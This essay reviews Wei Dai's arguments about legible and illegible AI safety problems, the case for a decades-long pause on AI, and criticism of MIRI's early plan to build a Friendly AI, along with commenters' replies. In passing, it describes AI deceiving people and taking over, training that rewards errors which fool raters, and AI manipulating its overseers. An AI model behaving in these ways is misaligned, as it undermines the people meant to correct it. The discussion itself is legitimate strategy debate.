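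Dai wrote that the length of the list made him feel somewhat hopeless about getting the right people to understand it all. He thought the main weakness of his efforts was that they had reached few people outside LessWrong. When someone suggested a book, he said he wasn't motivated to write one by hand but would see how far a language model could get with his old posts and comments. He also hoped that future AI advisers might explain the problems to leaders, though this would require AI that is good at philosophy. He was still raising the subject in his 2026 interview with Forethought.

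### Would leaders really wait?

Many commenters doubted that leaders would hold back an AI even if they understood its problems. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought that competition would push companies to deploy even if someone clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third compared AI with other online software, which companies often release with known bugs because they can fix them later.

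Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible problems" is replaced with "problems that are actually likely to hold back deployment". The revised argument is sound in its logic but applies to fewer problems. If only political embarrassments and help with weapons are likely to hold back deployment, it gives no reason to avoid most other safety research.

The argument may not apply to the case that prompted it. One critic thought it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down over an inadequate model spec, the document that describes how its AI should behave. Without Carlsmith's help on the document, the critic said, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon but with worse instructions.

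The objection also counts against the more hopeful half of Dai's argument, because explaining another problem to leaders gains little if they ignore the ones they already understand. One commenter thought that AI companies would not use solutions to metaethics and metaphilosophy even if someone gave them the solutions. The commenter expected companies to put profit first almost every time, because investors would pressure or replace a leader who slowed down, and therefore wanted to weaken the big companies and spread control of AI more widely.

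Dai shared the worry about markets but disagreed with the proposed remedy. Many small developers would still compete with one another, and he saw no reason to expect the average person to care more about metaphilosophy than the head of an AI company does. He thought the world would have to override the market through international agreements and government regulation. On this view, governments most need to understand the problems, because they can restrain every competitor at once, which no single company can do.

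Failed research on a legible problem can also delay deployment. A commenter gave the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's rules. If researchers keep finding that attacks succeed and defences don't, their results could support more cautious policies. Dai's second premise therefore applies to work that solves a legible problem, or seems to, but not to work that shows how hard the problem is.

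### Side effects of work on legible problems

John Wentworth broadly agreed with Dai. He worried that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and this concerned him more than the false confidence such progress might give people. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings of a model's answers. He did not explain the mechanism in the thread, but such training can reward mistakes that look good to the raters. This harm does not depend on leaders waiting for anything, so it would remain even if Dai's first premise were false.

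Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop the same training method, takes a more favourable view of it. In a footnote, Dai restated Christiano's position that some problems that are hard to see, such as aligning AI too capable for people to supervise, may be impossible to solve without first learning to align current models. On this view, work on the legible problem builds the knowledge and skills needed for the less legible ones. Dai said he would question how strong this dependence is and how promising the current approaches are, and would ask Christiano whether there were even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

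That last question does not really answer Christiano's point. There may well be more obscure problems, but if researchers must also solve the one Christiano has in mind, someone still has to do the groundwork for it. Dai's argument is then relevant to how many people should do that work and how many already do.

Wentworth was also suspicious of the general form of Dai's argument, that people should not do something good because others will respond badly. A common answer to such arguments, which he did not necessarily endorse, is that "good things are good". Dai replied that people in AI safety already accept similar reasoning about work that makes AI more capable. Wentworth thought that work was different because it directly builds something dangerous. Dai answered that a theoretical advance may only make it easier for someone else to build a more capable AI, and that even a finished system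 does harm only if people deploy it too early or fail to secure it.

Dai is right that people cannot reject his argument merely because it depends on how others will respond. They still have to judge how likely the bad response is, and a researcher who can fix a known danger today has reason to want good evidence that the fix will do harm before deciding against it.

Another commenter used Dai's point about the spectrum to argue against him. If a problem becomes legible gradually, trying to solve it may be one of the best ways to help people understand it. Leaders may take a vague danger more seriously once someone has built a small demonstration of it or shown that the obvious remedy fails. A related objection was that a problem may be best worked on when it is most legible, because researchers can then run experiments on it. Dai had compared legible and illegible problems that were equally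 easy to make progress on, but in practice the legible ones may be much easier.

### Whether the idea was new

Dai was surprised that nobody had pointed him to an earlier written version of such a simple argument. He took this as evidence that people's strategic thinking falls far short of what AI requires, and wondered what else they were missing.

One commenter said the idea was already familiar and cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagined a company close to building an AI that would transform the world, with less careful rivals not far behind. He asked what technical research he could do now to improve the company's plan, assuming the company was handling alignment as sensibly as it could. The commenter took this to mean looking for problems that the company had not yet noticed but would notice before deployment. This is close to Dai's idea, but it implies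 only that work on problems the company already sees adds little, while Dai also claims that such work can do harm.

The commenter thought the disagreement was over which problems are legible to decision-makers. Dai tends to treat technical safety problems as legible and philosophical ones as hidden. Many technical researchers believe that executives and policymakers do not understand the technical problems either. They may also expect those problems to become obvious as AI improves, in which case researchers should prepare solutions now instead of trying to persuade people. The commenter mostly sympathised with Dai, who doubts that the philosophical problems will ever become obvious.

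Someone else suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, was already acting on Dai's idea by warning the public about AI. Dai agreed in part but thought the institute focused too much on one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. He thought that after a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers would see no further reason to hold AI back, even though many other problems would remain.

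### Problems that nobody can point to

One persistent critic feared that Dai's argument would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing". The critic suspected that people neglect many obscure problems for good reason, and that a problem is less likely to cause a catastrophe the longer it has existed without anyone explaining how it could. The critic also thought that most of the philosophical problems Dai raised could wait if the first very capable AI accepted correction.

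Dai referred the critic to an older list of philosophical problems in alignment and to a philosopher who thought they were important but saw little interest in such work among AI researchers. The philosopher's view supports the claim that the field neglects the problems, but one person's opinion is weak evidence that they matter. Manipulation supports Dai's case better, because it can affect the people who are supposed to correct the AI. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai urged philosophers to explain the problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public instead of trying to solve them directly, which he thought was very hard and probably not the best use of their time.

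Dai's list of problems ends with a fallback that came out of a discussion with a commenter, Will Petillo. People could try to convince leaders that there are probably important safety problems that neither the leaders nor their advisers can see. Leaders who accepted this would realise how risky it is to deploy an AI just because every problem they know of looks solved. Dai thinks this might achieve more than explaining the problems one by one.

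The fallback, a warning about unnamed problems, has the advantage that leaders don't need to understand metaphilosophy. But it does not tell them how long to wait or what to look for, and a leader with a rival close behind could accept the warning and deploy anyway. Dai's critic thought the best way to persuade leaders would be to show them a problem that had once seemed obscure and later turned out to be a clear danger, but saw few such problems on Dai's list. Dai says that some have become more legible.

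The clearest example is probably alignment itself, which few political or business leaders had heard of twenty years ago. The critic had asked Dai not to use this example because they had accepted the need for alignment for as long as they could remember, but most of the leaders Dai wants to reach have not.

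## The case for a long pause

Wei Dai wants the world to stop building more capable AI, or to slow down greatly, and thinks this may have to last decades. He would use the time to help people get better at philosophy and strategy and to raise human intelligence, so that more capable people could work on the problems no one can solve now.

Dai has held a version of this view for over twenty years. In 2004 the group that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) planned to build a Friendly AI, a powerful AI made to be reliably good for humanity. He suggested that the group might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and planning how to make people more intelligent.

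### A pause that ends too soon

Dai thinks a pause on AI would end too early if its only justification were the fear that AI will deceive people and take over, which is the main fear of many people who want to slow AI down. He made this point to Connor Leahy in September 2023, in the comments on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. Leahy hoped to buy time through regulation, such as a legal limit on the computing power companies may use to train a model. Dai asked what would happen if someone then solved alignment quickly, or found a solution that merely looked good enough to the people in charge. The reason for the pause would be gone, and everyone working on other problems would lose the time they had been counting on.

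Leahy replied that a real solution would be good news, because aligned AI could help with science and make society more stable. He expected a dangerous period afterwards in which people misuse AI, but he saw no good future that avoids it. Dai answered that people need time to prepare for that period too, and that the sooner researchers solve alignment, the less time there will be. Leahy still thought an imperfect pause would provide useful time.

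A short pause is better than none, but campaigners can also choose which reasons to give for it. If they tell the public from the start that AI takeover is one danger among several, a breakthrough in alignment is less likely to end the pause. Leahy put survival first, while Dai said that, selfishly, he was a bit more scared of living in a dystopia run by narrowly aligned AI than of everyone dying, though he was less sure about this from an impartial point of view.

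### Risks other than takeover

Dai returned to these other problems in late 2025. On 9 October the philosopher William MacAskill urged the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, to take on more of the problems that advanced AI will bring (*Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, 2025). In a reply he also posted to LessWrong, Dai said that at least one of these problems probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. He gave three examples.

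One reason for a long pause is the welfare of AI systems. To treat them well, people may need to understand consciousness, which philosophers have struggled with for a very long time. Another is AI persuasion, because defending against it may require work in metaphilosophy that could take decades.

His remaining example is concentration of power. Dai suspects that the economics of advanced AI may favour it so strongly that no good solution exists. If so, a pause would only postpone the problem, although that might still be worth a lot to the people who live in the meantime. Dai has arguably lived under totalitarianism and heard many stories about it from his parents. He thinks advanced AI makes totalitarianism more likely, and he supports a pause partly to allow time to work out how to prevent it.

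Dai also feared that MacAskill's programme could hinder a pause. It would create a group of people whose jobs and standing depended on having promising approaches to these problems, and they might be slow to admit that the approaches needed decades. This is a guess about human behaviour, and MacAskill is a partial counterexample, since he replied that he favoured slowing AI down, particularly once it reaches about human level.

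### How much more a longer pause is worth

MacAskill disagreed about length. He suggested that if AI is rapidly improving its own software, stretching that period from six months to a year is worth at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty. The shorter extension is also far easier to achieve.

Dai thinks short pauses may be worth surprisingly little compared with long ones. If a good future requires people to solve several problems, solving most of them may not help much. The table illustrates this with four independent problems and invented numbers. Its rows are evenly spaced in time.

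| | Chance of solving any one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 0.4% |
| After one period | 50% | 6% |
| After two periods | 75% | 32% |
| After three periods | 100% | 100% |

The first period adds about 6 percentage points to the chance of complete success and the last adds 68. This depends on three strong assumptions. All four problems have to be essential, so that solving three is worth nothing. They also have to be independent, because if one breakthrough would solve them all, the two columns would be the same. And progress on each has to stay steady until a solution is certain, although research often slows once people have found the easy answers.

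Dai's own example allows for this slowing. He gives the chance of solving one problem as 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If x is in years, the chance of failure halves every decade, so the chance of success rises from 50% to 75%, 88% and 94% after one, two and three decades. The chance of solving all four problems rises from 6% to 32%, 59% and 77%. The second decade adds slightly more than the first, but the third adds less. The gain per year rises for only the first ten years and then falls.

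On this curve, going from six months to a year adds about 1 percentage point to the chance of solving all four problems, and going from ten years to twenty adds 27. Much of this apparent support for Dai over MacAskill comes from assuming that each problem takes decades, which MacAskill would dispute. That assumption produces a large difference even for a single problem, where the short extension adds less than 2 points and the long one adds 12.5.

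Dai had two further reasons to expect increasing returns. If people use the pause to raise human intelligence, each new generation of researchers could speed up the work. People might also eventually understand enough to make a good decision about AI, and the last bit of progress needed to get there would be very valuable. Both reasons favour a pause of decades, since the first more intelligent researchers would have to grow up before they could help.

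Another commenter thought a pause might be ten times more useful if it came later, when AI could help with the problems. Dai asked why there should be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would create institutions and a precedent for later ones, and that people could use it to make AI better at philosophy. Otherwise, he expected the later pause to begin with AI that is excellent at mathematics and at manipulating people but not much help with the questions that matter most. He accepted that the best timing is unclear if the world can manage only one short pause.

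### The race to build a Friendly AI

Dai's fullest attack on the alternative to pausing is *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, which he posted on 3 December 2025. Its target is MIRI's plan, as of about 2013, to build a Friendly AI that would change the world. MIRI gave the plan up mainly because alignment turned out to be very hard, so a defender might say that it was worth trying until people knew this. Dai argues that it was a bad plan even if alignment was easy:

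1. MIRI would have built new or controversial philosophy into the AI, which is the mistake he calls rolling your own metaethics.
2. A small team could not have been confident of finding every hidden safety problem. If the team was careful it would never have launched the AI, and if it launched the AI anyway it was reckless.
3. Success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world.
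4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI to do this if they had known about it, so MIRI would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
5. The plan was bound to draw competitors into the race, among them DeepMind and OpenAI, and it left people who wanted a pause struggling for attention and money.

Dai thinks many of these arguments apply to the companies now in the race. Any of them could end up with enormous power, and none has the broad scientific agreement and public support that a recent statement on superintelligence demands. In another post, Dai complained that several companies are forcing advanced AI on everyone, each believing or claiming to be trying to save the world. He wants campaigners to use these arguments so that the case for a pause no longer rests entirely on the technical difficulty of alignment.

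One commenter was not convinced by the second argument. If a team really had a solution, had checked it many times and had found a sane way to govern its use, the commenter would probably want it to go ahead. Dai replied with an example from cryptography, where researchers have published proofs that widely used methods were secure, and others have found years later that the proofs relied on a false assumption. A small team working fast and in secret would be much less likely to catch such a mistake.

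The commenter answered that experts do build systems that are probably secure, so amateurs' overconfidence does not show that nobody can know. That is true, but secrecy would rule out the long public review that gives cryptographers their confidence.

### Was that really the plan?

Dai's post originally described MIRI's aim as building a Friendly AI "to take over the world". Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, objected strongly. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, and had understood the plan as making technical progress, building a research field and improving the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions. He thought trying to take over the world was very different from advising whoever builds very powerful AI to use it to end the race.

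Dai changed the phrase to "world-altering" but kept the argument. He said he was describing an earlier period than the one Habryka knew, and there is good evidence for this. In a video that was online by 2011, Eliezer Yudkowsky explained the organisation's reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." In the mid-2010s the plan apparently shifted to a more limited AI for a single decisive task, such as destroying the chips that rivals would need. Dai objects to that plan too, because he thinks everyone would start making new chips the next day.

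After rereading the old discussions, Habryka was more willing to accept that people had really debated whether to build a Friendly AI, but he thought Yudkowsky had been fairly open about his doubts and had given real weight to Dai's side. In a discussion of *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, its writer suspected that Dai overstates MIRI's intention to build the AI itself because he is so keen to show that people are bad at strategy. The dispute matters for judging MIRI, but much less for judging today's companies, which are openly trying to build very powerful AI.

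### Bad at strategy too

The newer part of Dai's case concerns strategy. He thinks MIRI's plan was bad, and he wonders why so few people argued against it and whether anyone had the job of thinking about how humanity should handle a technology like AI. He asks readers to imagine an alien species behaving this way and to judge its chances.

Dai now thinks poor strategy may be an even greater danger than poor philosophy, because people who are good at strategy could realise that they might be missing something and stop in time, even if they are bad at philosophy. Without good strategy, people could avoid the philosophical mistakes and still make disastrous decisions. He fears that AI will also be bad at strategy. Making AI better at it might help people to choose well, but would also make a misaligned AI more dangerous. Improving human strategy is safer, but there is no obvious way to do it.

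He therefore returns to the idea of a pause, which would allow time to work this out. But a pause of several decades would itself require great strategic skill. Governments would have to agree on what to forbid, catch anyone who cheated, and recognise when it was safe to start again. If people are as bad at strategy as Dai believes, they may well run the pause badly.

### Byrnes's reply

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued the other side because nobody else had, describing his reply as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He had always understood MIRI's position to be that its plan was very bad and every other plan was worse. To answer that position, Dai had to compare the plan with an alternative, not just list its faults.

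Byrnes also thought that Dai had blamed the plan for the effects of publicity. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, first heard of human-level AI in a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced the company's founders to an investor. Neither event required MIRI to build anything. Dai himself had asked MIRI in 2004 to do more to publicise the dangers of AI, and that publicity might also have attracted competitors. This is a good answer to the fifth argument, but it doesn't address the other four.

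Byrnes did not deny those four faults. He thought any project to build such an AI, including a large international one, would share them. He also thought someone would eventually build one, because doing so takes good ideas more than vast computing power. In his view, people should try to delay it but could not do so forever. As he understood Yudkowsky's current view, the most anyone could hope for was an extra decade or two.

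Dai's alternative was to delay AI while using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptionally intelligent people, some of whom would work on Friendly AI as adults. He credits the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who discussed it in 1993, with the general idea of increasing human intelligence before building AI. Byrnes replied that today's geniuses mostly don't work on AI safety, and have done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. He argued that a world with more of them would probably make faster progress on both and reach the same bad outcome sooner.

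He considered several ways around this. One was that extremely clever people might know better than to build dangerous AI, even if moderately clever people do not, but he saw little sign that intelligence and good judgement about AI go together. The new geniuses would not be running countries or companies either, because millions of people are already cleverer than those who do. Parents might one day be able to select for personality as well, but the science doesn't exist yet, and Byrnes saw no reason to expect them to choose careful truth-seekers over ambitious founders.

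This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to enhance intelligence without a pause, but Dai wants both. If governments really prevented people from building more capable AI, the new researchers could speed up safety work without speeding up the race. But if Byrnes is right that AI mainly needs ideas, those researchers might also find ways to build it cheaply and secretly. And if a pause can realistically last only a decade or two, the first of them would be starting their careers just as it ended.

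### Too short, too long or too expensive

Another critic was even more pessimistic and had believed since the early 1990s that no pause would ever last long enough to be useful. The critic expected a "speed bump" at most and thought nobody could change this. Nobody can be that certain, but Dai has not explained in much detail how to get rival governments to hold back for decades.

Others doubted that decades would be enough, because people have tried for centuries to solve some of the problems on Dai's list. For example, they still have no reliable way to make someone with delegated power serve the people they act for, which is partly why concentrated power is dangerous. Dai hopes that more capable people would do better, so this objection is strongest if enhancement fails.

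A third objection is that unsolved philosophy is a weak reason for a policy with such large drawbacks. One critic feared that Dai would define a problem so broadly that nobody could solve it, then use the lack of a solution to justify a pause without showing that the problem matters that much. The critic thought people could get perhaps 80 or 90% of the value of the future through a mix of philosophy and political bargaining between groups with different values. Dai calls philosophical difficulty an *additional* reason to pause, so his case doesn't rest on it alone. But his case depends on it more as the pause gets longer, since the other reasons might stop applying first.

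One opponent of a long pause estimated that delaying major medical advances by a decade could contribute to the early deaths of about a billion people alive today. That figure looks high, because about 60 million people die each year, but even a fraction of that many deaths would be terrible. To justify the pause, Dai would have to show that it prevents something worse or makes a good future much more likely.

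The pause might also never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* contrasts brief moratoriums, such as the voluntary halt to some genetic engineering research in 1974, with those that governments later turned into indefinite bans. It considers an indefinite pause substantially worse than a brief one and probably harmful overall. Dai's proposal is especially open to this worry because he suggests continuing the pause until the overall risk is acceptable, and people who cannot agree on how to judge philosophical progress may never agree that they have made enough.

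### If there is no pause

Someone who was considering funding work on these problems agreed with Dai about the pause, but asked what a person with a billion dollars to spend on AI labour should have the AIs do if the pause never came.

Dai said he would probably want strategic advice from the AIs first, though this would depend on what they were good at and how far people could trust them. He meant advice on the largest decisions, since companies will train AI to carry out ordinary plans anyway. A person could begin by asking a strategically competent AI what questions to ask it and how else to spend the money. Such an AI might also help persuade leaders to take good advice, which they might not otherwise seek or believe.

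He added, more hopefully, that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, because scientists have to wait for experiments. But the lack of experiments in philosophy and strategy also makes it harder to train AI in them, so the second-best plan relies on a skill that Dai doubts AI will develop by default.

The same person asked MacAskill which of three positions he held:

- The world ought to pause for decades but won't, so the best remaining option is to make AI better at philosophy and hope that this is enough.
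- Aligned AI will not corrupt people's values by accident, so it would be enough to give everyone a share of the universe and help them trade.
- AI should take over the philosophical decisions completely, because it will be at least as good at them as the people who would otherwise be in charge.

The questioner supported the third position by suggesting that Claude already reasons about philosophy better than the US president or Elon Musk. Dai pointed out that different people may get very different answers from AI, and wondered what answers Musk was getting from Grok.

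MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to progress towards AI smarter than people. In 2026, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* judged some pause or slowdown "relatively likely", though it was unclear what China would do.
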